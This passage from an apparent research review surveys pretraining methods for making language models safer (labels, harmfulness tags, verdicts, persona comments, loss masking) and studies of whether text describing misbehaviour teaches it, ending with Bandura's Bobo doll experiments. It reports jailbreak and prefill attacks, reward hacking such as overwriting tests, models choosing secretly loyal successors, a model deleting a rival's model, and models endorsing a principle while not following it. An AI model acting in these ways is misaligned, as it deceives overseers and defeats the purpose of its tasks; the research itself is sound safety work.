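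The rest of the prompt can also weaken the good token's effect. Korbak and colleagues had another model write prompts meant to provoke offensive replies over ten rounds, using the most successful prompts from each round as examples for the next. Conditional training led to much less toxic replies than ordinary training, but their toxicity kept rising and showed no clear sign of levelling off. Labelling single sentences worked much better than labelling whole documents, perhaps because the model then sees harmless sentences that follow harmful ones.

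A model trained this way also learns to predict the labels, and after an insult it may well predict the bad label. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a longer account of the same experiments, describes preventing this by setting the probability of both label tokens to zero during generation. It also suggests that ordinary text is unfamiliar to such a model because that text has no labels.

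*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023), from the chip company NVIDIA, shows the effect of leaving the label out more clearly. The researchers scored passages of 2,000 tokens with Perspective and put a plain-English label, such as "This is a toxic post", before most of those that scored 0.5 or more. Most passages that scored below 0.1 got the opposite label, and about 65% of all passages got none. The researchers then prompted models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with the openings from RealToxicityPrompts.

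When the non-toxic label preceded the prompt, models trained on labelled text were 61% less likely than ordinary models to produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. Without the label, the reduction was roughly 7%. Deleting the toxic passages from the training data gave a 17% reduction. Labelling therefore works less well than deletion if the user forgets the label, as one would expect from a model that has still trained on all the toxic text.

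Prabhumoye and colleagues did not use the toxic label in their toxicity tests, but one version of it was an instruction to complete the text "in a toxic manner". Training on that version gave the models practice at following a request that an abusive user might make. About 3.7% of passages carried some kind of toxic label, which comes to 3.6 million passages in the smaller training runs.

### Tags inside the text

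Maini and colleagues placed SafeLM's harmfulness tag at random positions within harmful passages and never in safe ones. With tags at 5% of positions, the first appears after about 20 tokens on average, so the model predicts most of a long harmful passage with a tag already in its context. To that extent, the method resembles conditional training.

The tag is more useful as a detector. If it fills about one position in 20 of a harmful passage and none of a safe one, a well-trained model should give it a probability of

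p(tag next | text) ≈ 0.05 · p(the passage is harmful | text).

A tag probability of 0.04 would then mean that the model assigns a probability of about 80% to the passage being harmful. Safe Beam Search, the guided decoding method behind SafeLM's lowest attack success rates, uses the tag probability to filter continuations. Ordinary beam search keeps several unfinished continuations at once, extends each with its most likely next tokens and retains the most probable results. Safe Beam Search first checks how probable the tag would be as the next token in each extended continuation and discards the half with the highest values. It then keeps the most probable of the rest.

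Here is one step with invented numbers, for a program that keeps a single continuation of "Your parcel is waiting. Please".

| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability of the tag after it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 0.40 | 0.030 | Discarded as risky |
| click | 0.25 | 0.035 | Discarded as risky |
| collect | 0.15 | 0.004 | Kept |
| bring | 0.05 | 0.002 | Dropped as less likely |

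One weakness of the test is that it only compares candidates with each other. The program discards half of them however safe or dangerous they are. If someone asks for a scam and all four continuations are fraudulent, the program keeps the two least fraudulent and continues.

Maini and colleagues tried tag rates of 3%, 5% and 10%, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. After further training on mathematics, a model with tags in pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for a model with tags only in post-training. But the 8% matches the result for the full SafeLM recipe, which also includes rewritten pages and refusals, while the other model had ordinary pretraining, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the timing of the tags.

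### A verdict after the text

Li and colleagues, who built the invented medical world, put their safety verdicts after each passage and call the method Safety Reflection Pretraining. An "Unsafe" verdict comes with a marker that ends the text, so the model learns to stop there. In post-training, they add the same verdicts to the assistant's responses and also insert a verdict on the user's request before the response begins.

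Because the verdict comes after the passage, it does not teach the model to write the passage differently. It protects the reader only by ending the response early. In one example, an attacker asks how to break into a car and supplies the first words of the answer. The model finishes one garbled sentence about a wedge, labels it unsafe and stops. This works for instructions, which are of little use without the remaining steps. But an insult is complete after one sentence, so the verdict comes too late unless a program holds back the text until the model has given its verdict.

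The main models have 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu. The table shows how often they complied with harmful requests under two kinds of attack.

| Where the verdicts appeared | Attacker starts the answer | Optimised string added (two sets of requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 21.2%, 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4%, 60.2% |
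| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9%, 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9%, 1.6% |

Verdicts in pretraining alone did not help, and on one set they made results worse. Post-training accounts for about four fifths of the fall in the first column. Including verdicts in pretraining as well still helped, partly because the model became better at judging responses. It recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% when the verdicts appeared only in post-training, though it also raised slightly more false alarms. More frequent verdicts also helped. In smaller models, attacks that supplied the start of the answer succeeded 21% of the time with a verdict every 100 words and 39% of the time with one every 300.

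SafeLM was more vulnerable than the model with both kinds of verdict in all of these attacks. The difference was largest after further training on harmful examples, when SafeLM complied with more than three quarters of requests and the verdict model with 7%. The 7% figure is for a setting where a company controls the whole process. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of each model's own post-training examples into the attacker's data, and they began each of the verdict model's responses with the token that opens a verdict. Without these two measures, the verdict model complied with 79.5% of requests, and even harmless further training raised its compliance rate from zero to about 21%.

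SafeLM also refused ordinary requests more often. A judge model rated it helpful on 89% of them, compared with 96% for the verdict model. SafeLM did better on tests of general knowledge, but it had trained on about six times as many tokens. The two models differ in so much of their data and post-training that comparing them can't tell us whether verdicts are better than rewriting. FineWeb-Edu also contains little hostile text, so we don't know how well verdicts would keep a model from taking on the voice of a forum like 4chan.

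### Comments by a second speaker

Synthetic Persona Pretraining adds a persona's reaction to a text rather than a verdict on it. Minder and colleagues had a language model read the beginning of each document and write a comment in the first person, guided by a "constitution" of 35 articles on matters such as honesty, harm and human dignity. For the parcel email, a comment might read, "I wouldn't send this, because it frightens people into handing over their card details." The real comments average 53 tokens and cite the relevant articles. Each is inserted at a random point in its document, after a special token that later introduces the assistant's replies.

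The researchers added comments to every document that SafeLM's classifier scored 3 or higher, and to a random sample of harmless documents with the same total length. In total, they commented on 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the collection, but the comments made up only 0.55% of the tokens. Many of the supposedly harmful documents were not harmful. When Claude Opus 4.6 rescored 975 documents with the top score of 5, it gave about 2.7% of them a 5 again and 61% a 0 or 1. Typical mistakes were chemical safety sheets and internet domain records.

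The network cannot attend to a comment when it predicts the rest of the document, so the comment can't inform its predictions of the scam email. The model is therefore trained to reproduce the fraudster's voice just as an ordinary model is, and it learns the commentator's voice as well. In the terms of the persona account, training adds the commentator to the model's characters without removing any.

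Minder and colleagues compared five models with 3 billion parameters, each pretrained on a collection of 500 billion tokens and then given the same post-training. One had ordinary pretraining, and another was trained without the documents that had been scored 3 or higher. The other three had comments in their training data, one throughout pretraining, one only in midtraining, and one in both.

On questions about which of four actions fits the constitution, the model with comments throughout chose correctly 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model. The researchers also tested moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. In one, an AI finds faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug and has to choose between reporting them and keeping the drug available. The model with comments throughout chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary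 model. Models with comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among their values, while the ordinary, filtered and midtraining-only models put learning and creativity first, which the constitution does not mention. The exception was accepting correction by humans, where the ordinary model did best.

Timing mattered less for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its refusals. All three models with comments resisted jailbreaks better than the ordinary and filtered models did, and comments in midtraining alone worked at least as well as comments throughout. All five models refused ordinary requests about equally often, so the gain did not come from general caution.

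The tests of values and dilemmas compare the probabilities of given answers, so they don't show what a model would do in a free conversation. With smaller models, trained on 100 billion tokens, the gain on dilemmas was only about 2 points and the ranking of values did not change. The effect may grow with scale, as the researchers argue, but they trained only one model per condition, and their error margins leave out differences between training runs. None of the tests measured how often a model produces toxic text after a hostile opening, so a model that chooses well in a dilemma might still continue an angry rant as angrily as before.

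### Why post-training has to match the persona

At the end of pretraining, the comments seemed to have made very little difference. The model trained with comments throughout scored 52.1% on the constitution questions and the ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could be chance. The gap on the dilemmas was also 2.8 points. The large gaps appeared only after post-training, although both models trained on the same 300,000 conversations in that stage.

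In those conversations, the assistant speaks like the commentator because the same model wrote both the comments and the responses, using the same constitution and reflective first person. Minder and colleagues tried the same prompts with the original, more conventional answers. The comments then helped little on the dilemmas, and the jailbreak success rate of the model with comments at both stages was 39% instead of 12%. Many of the speakers a model has learned to imitate could give a conventional answer, so training on one does not particularly favour the commentator. Using the same special token in post-training as in pretraining made little difference, which suggests that what the assistant says matters more than the token in front of it.

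To test whether the matched conversations alone had taught the values, the researchers removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked questions that called for that article. The ordinary model never cited the missing article. The model with comments throughout cited it at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five articles, so it must have carried something over from pretraining. However, the test measured whether the models cited an article, which is easier than acting on it.

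The link between assistant and commentator is also easy to damage. Resistance to jailbreaks collapsed when the researchers removed the direction for refusal from the network or just changed the conversation format. The models trained with comments lost the most resistance, but they kept their lead on values after either change. Further training on chemistry lessons raised compliance with plain harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the comments gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry examples brought compliance back to about 2%.

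### Reading without predicting

All the methods so far train the model to predict the harmful words. Loss masking does not. Each token's term in the loss gets a factor mₜ, which is 1 if the model should learn to predict the token and 0 if it should only read it:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

Suppose that a warning follows the parcel email, and that m is 0 for the email and 1 for the warning. Training then doesn't reward the model for predicting "fee" after "redelivery". The email still affects the weights, because the model has to use its small sum, deadline and link to predict the warning. The model learns what to say about such an email, p(warning | email), without being trained to produce the email.

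Masking the loss on harmful text lets a model learn from that text only if unmasked text follows in the same window. For their filtered model, Minder and colleagues left the harmful documents in place to keep the order of the data identical, and masked every token in them. Each document had its own window, so the harmful text couldn't affect any token that counted towards the loss, and the result was the same as deleting it.

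In midtraining, the model trained only on the comments, with the documents masked as described above and kept as context. But it had already trained on those documents with the full loss. Masking them the second time taught the model to react to them but could not undo what it had learned from them before.

A better test is one of their smaller experiments, in which a model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained with comments throughout pretraining and the loss on harmful documents was always masked. It resisted jailbreaks slightly better than the ordinary model but did hardly any better on the constitution questions. Perhaps a model has to learn to predict a text to understand it well enough to comment on it. The result could also be due to chance, since the five main models of that size scored only between 26% and 37% on these questions, where guessing gives 25%. The researchers did not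 measure whether the masked model wrote less toxic text, the difference one would most expect.

### Missing labels and requests for the bad one

The model learns different things under each of these methods, so the methods fail in different ways. Where no experiment has tested a failure, the entry in the table is inferred from how the training method works.

| Method | What the model can still write | If the label, tag or verdict is missing | If a user wants the harmful version |
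|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad labels | Both kinds of text, each tied to its label | It writes a mixture, much like an ordinary model | The bad label asks for it directly |
| Harmfulness tags | Harmful text, mostly after a tag | Safe Beam Search has nothing to go on | A tag in the prompt may invite it |
| Verdicts | Harmful text, as before | It does not stop | Further training can remove the verdicts |
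| First-person comments | Harmful text, as before, and the commentator's replies | Another persona may answer | A hostile opening may bring out another persona |
| Loss masking | Only what it learned from unmasked text | Nothing changes, since it needs no label | It has had less practice |

A company that runs a model on its own servers can prevent some of these failures. It can add the good label to every prompt, block the special token for the bad one, and always use Safe Beam Search. Labels in plain English are harder to control, because a user can phrase the same request in many ways. A hostile opening may also override even the right label, as it did with CTRL's Wikipedia code.

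Once the weights are public, the user chooses the label, so conditional training could make abuse easier than ordinary training does. If 5% of the training sentences are toxic, an ordinary model writes a toxic sentence about 5% of the time without a prompt, but the same model trained with accurate labels would write one nearly every time after the bad token. Deletion and masking don't give users a label to exploit in this way. For a developer who plans to publish a model, masking followed by a comment is therefore the most attractive of these methods in theory, but it has the least evidence behind it. A direct test would train two models on the same hostile posts and comments, mask the posts for one of them, and compare how both continue a hostile opening.

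## Can text that describes or condemns a behaviour still teach it?

Rewriting, marking and commenting on harmful text all depend on a model being able to train on a description of bad behaviour without becoming more likely to behave that way. The consumer warning about the parcel email, for example, should teach a model how the fraud works without making it more likely to commit fraud. This is plausible, but researchers have changed how models act by training them on descriptions alone. Models have also come to treat claims as true after training on documents that labelled those claims false.

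### Learning without demonstrations

When a model follows an instruction in its prompt, researchers call this in-context learning. In out-of-context learning, the model applies information that appeared only in its training data. Suppose that many training documents say that a chatbot called Heron always answers in German, but none of them contains one of its answers. A user then tells the model that it is Heron and asks a question in English. If the model answers in German, it has learned the behaviour from descriptions alone.

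Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Taken out of context* that text describing a behaviour can teach it. They fine-tuned models on the description of a test and then gave them the test. To the researchers' surprise, the models could pass it, even though they had trained on no examples, as the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) points out. The researchers worried that a model might use what it had read about safety tests to score well on them and then behave harmfully after release.

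The effect of a description probably depends on whom it is about. A model trained on many warnings about parcel fraud can use them to predict what a fraudster will write next, which is harmless unless someone asks it to play a fraudster. A report that AI assistants often add invented fees to delivery notices is riskier, because post-training will turn the model into an AI assistant. If the persona account is right, the model may use the report as evidence about its own character. Most experiments on this question use text about AI, so they may overstate the danger of describing what human criminals do.

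### Stories about AI in the pretraining data

*Alignment Pretraining* tested how text about AI affects a model by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first trained on ordinary web text. The second trained on web text filtered with a list of terms to remove pages about AI and pages with sinister non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000. The filter removed about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction.

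The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and no synthetic documents covered them. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. For the last column, the researchers gave the models the same post-training and a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

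| Training data | Covered situations | Held-out topics | Covered situations, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discourse deleted | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, even with the ordinary pages about dangerous AI still in the training data. Deleting those pages as well lowered the rate only from 9% to 4%. A developer who can't find every bad example may therefore do better to add good ones.

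The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Guessing would give 50%, so a model that scores 51% has no clear preference for the misaligned action. The rise from 45% to 51% did not carry over to the held-out topics, and after post-training this model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training, which is also the argument for training on 4chan posts.

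However, both reassuring results depended on when the researchers added the documents to training. When they added them only in midtraining, the model chose the misaligned action 67% of the time in the covered situations and 60% of the time on held-out topics. When they added them in a short final stage, it did so 74% and 68% of the time. These models were trained on about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the model that was given such documents throughout training. Post-training reduced the rates in the covered situations to 42–43%, still well above the 34% for ordinary text, and the difference on held-out topics also persisted. The researchers can't clearly explain why the timing mattered.

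The fall from 45% to 31% after deletion is the most relevant result on whether condemning a behaviour can teach it, because the deleted pages would have included safety research and criticism as well as films about murderous robots. Text that warned against misaligned AI may therefore have contributed to the higher rate, but the experiment didn't separate warnings from stories that make their villains appealing. Answer position may also account for some of the gap. The model trained on ordinary text was the most inclined to pick an answer by its position, and the researchers averaged over both answer orders, which pulls such a model's score towards 50%.

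The type of good example also mattered. The researchers tried public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than documents about the situations in the questions. Much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, and a story about a loyal companion may not teach a small model what to do when it is offered secret control of its successor.

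All of these figures come from multiple-choice questions. They show what a model expects an AI to choose, which may differ from what the model itself would do during a long task with real tools. The researchers also trained only one model on each mixture.

### Documents for and against reward hacking

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, examines what models do when they carry out tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a score, the reward, for each attempt at a task. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as altering the test that checks a program instead of fixing the program.

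The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, published their results in January 2025 and described them as preliminary. They generated two sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. In one set, Claude hacks its reward whenever it can, and in the other it never does. Neither set contained an example of reward hacking. They continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat. In a typical task, the model had to write a persuasive review of a phone, and it counted as cheating if it hid the phone's faults. The table shows results for the largest model in one series and for a separate model called Haiku.

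| Measure | Before | After "always hacks" | After "never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward, largest model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The two sets of documents used terms connected with reward hacking about equally often, but models generally hacked more after training on the first set and less after training on the second. The exceptions were one model that did not hack more after the first set and another that did not hack less after the second. So the documents' claims about Claude made a difference, which partly answers the worry that a model will pick up an association from a text whatever the text claims.

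Even the documents that opposed reward hacking made the largest model reason more about reward. The researchers attribute this to some of the documents arguing that following the user's intentions is the best way to maximise reward. Those documents still presented reward, the motive for cheating, as the goal. A warning against fraud could have the same flaw if its main argument were that fraud is unprofitable.

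Realistic post-training removed the increase in the most serious misbehaviour, such as overwriting the tests, but left small increases in milder kinds. In a further experiment, the researchers used post-training to reduce reasoning about reward to low levels in every model, then trained the models on tasks that rewarded cheating. All of them cheated more, but those trained on the first set of documents reasoned about reward much more often. The documents had influenced how the models responded to later training, even though their effect had been hard to see beforehand.

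Neither set tests the effect of condemnation. The documents in the second set claim that Claude doesn't hack its reward, not that hacking is wrong. An article that condemns AI systems for often cheating would combine disapproval with the factual claim of the first set. No published experiment seems to have measured whether the disapproval or the factual claim would influence a model more.

Attitudes towards a behaviour in training text can also affect how a model generalises from learning that behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment in which models that learned to hack their rewards developed emergent misalignment. Training on documents that broke the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour eliminated the misalignment. Condemnations of cheating might make it worse, because they strengthen that link.

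Text that describes no misconduct can also influence a model's behaviour. In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code while giving them background information. In one scenario, a developer called Bob fears that a colleague's new model will make his work worthless, and the model being trained slips into an ordinary program a command that deletes the colleague's model. With such background in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B acted harmfully in 74% of training runs, and seven other models did so in 3% to 29%. The researchers report that models could also act harmfully when the background came from pretraining and the prompt did not mention it.

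### Documents labelled as false

Labelling a document as false seems a simple way to stop a model from believing it. Researchers say a model believes a claim if it treats the claim as true in its answers and uses it in related tasks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents for each of 24 false claims, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). The models generally used the false claims in practical tasks, such as writing a smart oven's program, and defended the more plausible ones in arguments with another model.

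The researchers then put a warning at the top of each document. The short version described the document as synthetic text "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version also listed the false parts. These warnings weakened belief in absurd claims, such as a new law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The models easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy when asked about them in a prompt, but did not apply the warning to what they learned in training.

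One framing did work, which was to turn the documents into conversations that each began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. When the researchers removed the instruction after training, the models did not believe the claims. The researchers think the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary truthful character. The same instruction worked less well at the top of a document, so the conversation format seems to have helped.

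In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) found that warnings were no better at stopping a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from believing false claims. One set of training documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and others described invented people and things. Each document had strongly worded warnings before and after it. The table shows how often the trained models treated the claims as false when asked about them.

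| Subject | No warning | Warnings | No warning, edited training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| An invented dentist | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% | 94% |

The warnings made almost no difference except for the dentist, where the result without warnings varied widely between runs. The last column shows the results of Penman's method, a small network called Goggles that edits the changes training makes to the model's weights. Penman first trained Goggles on other documents to steer those changes towards the answers of a model that has been told the documents are fictional. A simpler method also worked, which was to train the model on the documents and, at the same time, on answers from a copy that had been told they were fictional. The model then treated the claims as false 95% of the time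 for Sheeran and always for the dentist. Both methods shape how the model later answers questions, which a warning on the document does not do. Penman tested them only on an eight-billion-parameter model and only by training a small set of added weights.

These results concern facts, but Penman also cites an experiment on conduct. Mayne and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on demonstrations of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden, and it adopted the misbehaviour almost as often as a model trained on the same demonstrations without the label.

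### Why a warning has so little effect

The training loss probably explains this. Slocum and colleagues' documents average about 500 tokens, and a one-sentence warning has perhaps 20, so about 96% of the terms in the loss come from the false story. Those terms reward the model for predicting "Sheeran" as the winner, and nothing in the training penalises it for naming him when there is no warning. A model could learn to make the claim only after a warning, but learning to make it everywhere fits the training data just as well. Penman also suspects that the imbalance in length is part of the problem. Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues found that a solution that respects the warning is unstable, so further training moves the model away from it.

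This is compatible with the success of conditional training. Most of the benefit there depended on the researchers supplying the good label again when they generated text, whereas the questions about Sheeran came with no label. A label in the prompt can therefore steer what a model writes, even if the model does not learn from the label that the labelled text is false or wrong.

Unlike rewriting, adding a warning also leaves the original words in place. Rewriting the Sheeran story as an article about a hoax would replace most of the sentences that assert his victory with sentences that deny it. So these experiments are stronger evidence against adding warnings than against rewriting, unless the rewrite repeats the harmful passage under a disapproving introduction. A warning on a technical procedure has the same weakness, since every step remains in the text.

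### Endorsing a principle without acting on it

A model can also learn to state a principle without following it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), using an invented world in which the model chooses a crew for each trading voyage. They trained one version of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another version on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

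When a new case forced a choice between the motives, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time and the second maximised profit 92% of the time. The examples were consistent with both motives, so this difference came from the descriptions in the midtraining data. But replacing just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit made the first version follow the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

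Another model, trained with reinforcement learning instead of examples, sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the more profitable crew. A developer who tested only how these models describe their principles would have missed the change in their behaviour. Similarly, a model trained on rewritten fraud reports might explain well why fraud is wrong and still add a fee when a task rewards it for bringing in money.

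Baines and colleagues also compared descriptions with demonstrations. They left two of the seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. Midtraining on the charter raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules from 19% to 53%. However, many of the midtraining documents contained demonstrations. When the researchers replaced the demonstrations of those two rules with descriptions of the same length, the improvement shrank, both in GLM-4.5-Air and in a second, smaller model.

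If bad behaviour works in the same way, a rewrite that describes a scam should be less effective at teaching a model to commit it than the original email, which demonstrates it. But the charter experiments concern desirable conduct in an unfamiliar world. A model has already learned a great deal about fraud from other pages, which may make it easier for the model to learn the behaviour from a description.

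### What to put in a rewritten document

The framings had different effects on what models believe and on what they do.

| Framing | Belief | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that the text is false or forbidden | Little effect, except on absurd claims | Little effect on imitation of demonstrated misbehaviour |
| An instruction to pretend, in a conversation | Prevented belief | No direct test |
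| A claim that the assistant never does it | Not measured separately | Modest reduction in most models |
| A described alternative, in which an AI behaves well | Not measured separately | Large reduction, on multiple-choice questions |
| Condemnation alone | No direct test | No direct test |

The case for describing an alternative is the strongest, although it rests on questions about AI conduct and not on toxic writing. The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* often showed an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, which gave the model a choice to imitate as well as a behaviour to avoid. The warning about the parcel email tells customers to check with the delivery firm, but it doesn't describe what an assistant should do when asked to write such an email. A rewrite could add a short account of an assistant that recognises the request as fraud, declines, and offers to draft an honest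 delivery notice. That would probably influence the model's conduct more than another sentence condemning fraud.

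## What do studies of children and violent media suggest?

Maini and colleagues modelled SafeLM's training data partly on how children grow up. Children start in homes and classrooms where adults control what they see, and they learn about subjects like violence and discrimination in lessons that explain why these things are wrong. The safest pages correspond to early childhood, the rewritten pages to classroom discussion, and the refusal dialogues to learning to avoid bad influences. The researchers say developmental psychology inspired the refusals, but they cite no psychological studies to support the comparison.

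Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether children copy violence they watch, and whether it matters if the attacker is punished or an adult disapproves.

### Children and the Bobo doll

According to Texas Wesleyan University, most theories of aggression before 1961 held that it came from frustration or that children learned it because it brought them success. Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, thought children could learn it just by watching someone else.

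Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) tested whether children imitate an adult's aggression. They studied 36 boys and 36 girls from Stanford University's nursery school, with an average age of four years and four months, and divided them into three groups of 24 that were about equally aggressive to begin with. Children in the first group made potato prints in a corner while an adult attacked a Bobo doll, an inflatable figure five feet tall. The second group saw an adult quietly assemble a construction toy and ignore the doll. The third group saw no adult.

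The aggressive adult sat on the doll and punched its nose, hit its head with a mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it around the room, while saying things like "Sock him in the nose". The researchers chose unusual acts so they could recognise copying. Before the test, an experimenter frustrated every child, including those who had seen no adult, by offering attractive toys and taking them away after about two minutes. Each child then played for 20 minutes in a different room, which contained a smaller Bobo doll and a mallet, while observers watched through a one-way mirror.

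Of the 24 children who had seen the attack, 22 copied the adult's distinctive acts, while about 70% of the other children copied none. A third of those who had seen the attack also repeated the adult's harmless remarks, such as "He sure is a tough fella", which no child in the other groups did.

There is weaker evidence that watching the attack made children more aggressive in general. Those who had seen it punched the doll and played with toy guns about as much as the others. They used the mallet aggressively on other objects 20.0 times on average, compared with 13.3 times for children who had seen no adult, but that difference could be chance. Watching the calm adult may also have had an effect. Girls who did so used the mallet this way 0.5 times on average, compared with 13.1 times for girls who had seen no adult. With only 12 girls in each group, this result is tentative, but it resembles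 the finding that documents about well-behaved AI changed models' choices more than documents about badly behaved AI did.

In 1963 the same researchers compared the effects on children of watching a live attacker, a filmed attacker, and a filmed attacker dressed as a cartoon cat. Simply Psychology's *Bandura’s Bobo Doll Experiment on Social Learning*, a guide for students, reports that all three led to similar amounts of copying. Children who had seen any of them were about twice as aggressive as children who had seen none.

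### The attacker who was punished

In the experiment most relevant to rewriting, published in 1965, Bandura showed 66 children a five-minute film in which an adult nicknamed Rocky attacked a Bobo doll. In one version, Rocky then received sweets, a drink and praise for a "championship performance". In another, he was scolded, spanked and warned never to do it again. The third version showed no consequences.

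The children then played in a room with a doll. Those who had seen Rocky punished copied him less than the other two groups did. Bandura then offered every child fruit juice and stickers for copying what Rocky had done. Simply Psychology and UTEP's *Albert Bandura*, a page of university teaching notes, both report that the differences between the groups largely disappeared. The textbook publisher Macmillan concludes that the children had learned more than they first showed.

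So the children who saw the punishment had learned how to attack the doll about as well as the others, but the ending affected whether they copied the attack. If a language model learned the same way, a story in which the police arrest the sender of the parcel email would teach the trick as effectively as one in which he gets rich.

In *Social Learning Theory*, Bandura (1971) explains the result by separating learning a behaviour from performing it. Before people copy what they have watched, they have to pay attention to it, remember it, have the skills to do it, and have a reason to do it. Rocky's punishment mainly removed the reason. When an incentive supplies one, the hidden learning is, in Bandura's words, "promptly translated into action".

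UTEP goes further and says that reinforcement (reward or punishment) does not influence whether someone acquires a behaviour. Bandura more cautiously says that children who expect a behaviour to pay off may learn it better because they watch it more closely and rehearse it in their heads. In one experiment, children who watched a screen intently in a darkened room later copied the same amount whether or not the experimenters had promised a reward in advance, because they were already paying full attention.

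Learning is also easier to measure in people than in animals. An experimenter has to put a rat in a maze to find out whether it knows the way, but a person can describe the turns. Similarly, a model that accurately explains an email scam has learned something about it, even if it refuses to write the email.

### Objections to the experiments

The man who played the male attacker in the 1961 study also scored all 72 children. Simply Psychology lists observer bias among the study's weaknesses and says the observers knew which group each child was in. In the original paper, Bandura and colleagues say he knew this only for the children he had performed for, although children who had seen an attack often revealed their group by copying it. A second observer independently scored half of the children and agreed closely with him, so scoring bias is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the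 one the researchers found.

A more serious objection is that a Bobo doll is made for hitting. It bounces back up, and a child who has just seen an adult punch it may think that is how the game is played. The narrator of Macmillan's *Bandura's Bobo Doll*, a film about the experiments, answers that researchers need simulated targets, and that nobody would test bombardiers' training by having them bomb San Francisco. This is a good defence of using the doll to measure what children have learned, but it doesn't show that they would hit a person.

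Novelty probably added to the effect. In 1990 Guy Cumberbatch reported that children who had never played with a Bobo doll were five times as likely to copy the aggression as children who had. But novelty can't explain the difference between the groups in 1961, because the children who had not seen the attack also found a Bobo doll in the test room and rarely attacked it in the same way.

Galanaki and Malafantis (2022), in *Albert Bandura's experiments on aggression modeling in children*, offer a psychoanalytic explanation. They suggest that strange rooms, powerful adults and the loss of the toys made the children anxious, and that the children took on the attacker's role to feel less threatened. The frustration of losing the toys cannot explain the results alone, since every group went through it. The rest of the explanation is hard to test, and they acknowledge that no research data support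 it. They also raise the ethical problem of exposing small children to violence when the effects are unknown.

The children came from a single nursery school, mostly from white, middle-class families, and the researchers tested them within minutes of the attack. Longer-lasting effects are possible. ShortCutsTV (2017), a set of teaching notes, describes an experiment by Suzuki and Lucas in which rats that repeatedly watched unfamiliar pairs fight became more aggressive for 16 days, while a single exposure had no comparable effect. Children also vary widely. In *An examination of individual susceptibility to the influence of aggressive film models*, Kniveton and Stephenson (1973) pointed out that nobody had shown that the tendency to imitate was a consistent trait, so a child who copies one film may not copy the next.

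These objections mostly concern whether the experiments' results apply to real violence. They do less to weaken the distinction between learning and performance, which depends only on the finding that the children could reproduce Rocky's acts when someone gave them a reason to.

### How much violent media matters

The Bobo doll experiments started a long dispute over violent films and, later, video games. The psychologists Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman argue that violent media is one of many causes of aggression. Their meta-analyses, which combine hundreds of studies, find small but reliable effects. Christopher Ferguson replies that journals favour positive results and that many studies measure aggression badly. His 2015 meta-analysis found only negligible effects of video games on young people. Simply Psychology describes the question as unresolved.

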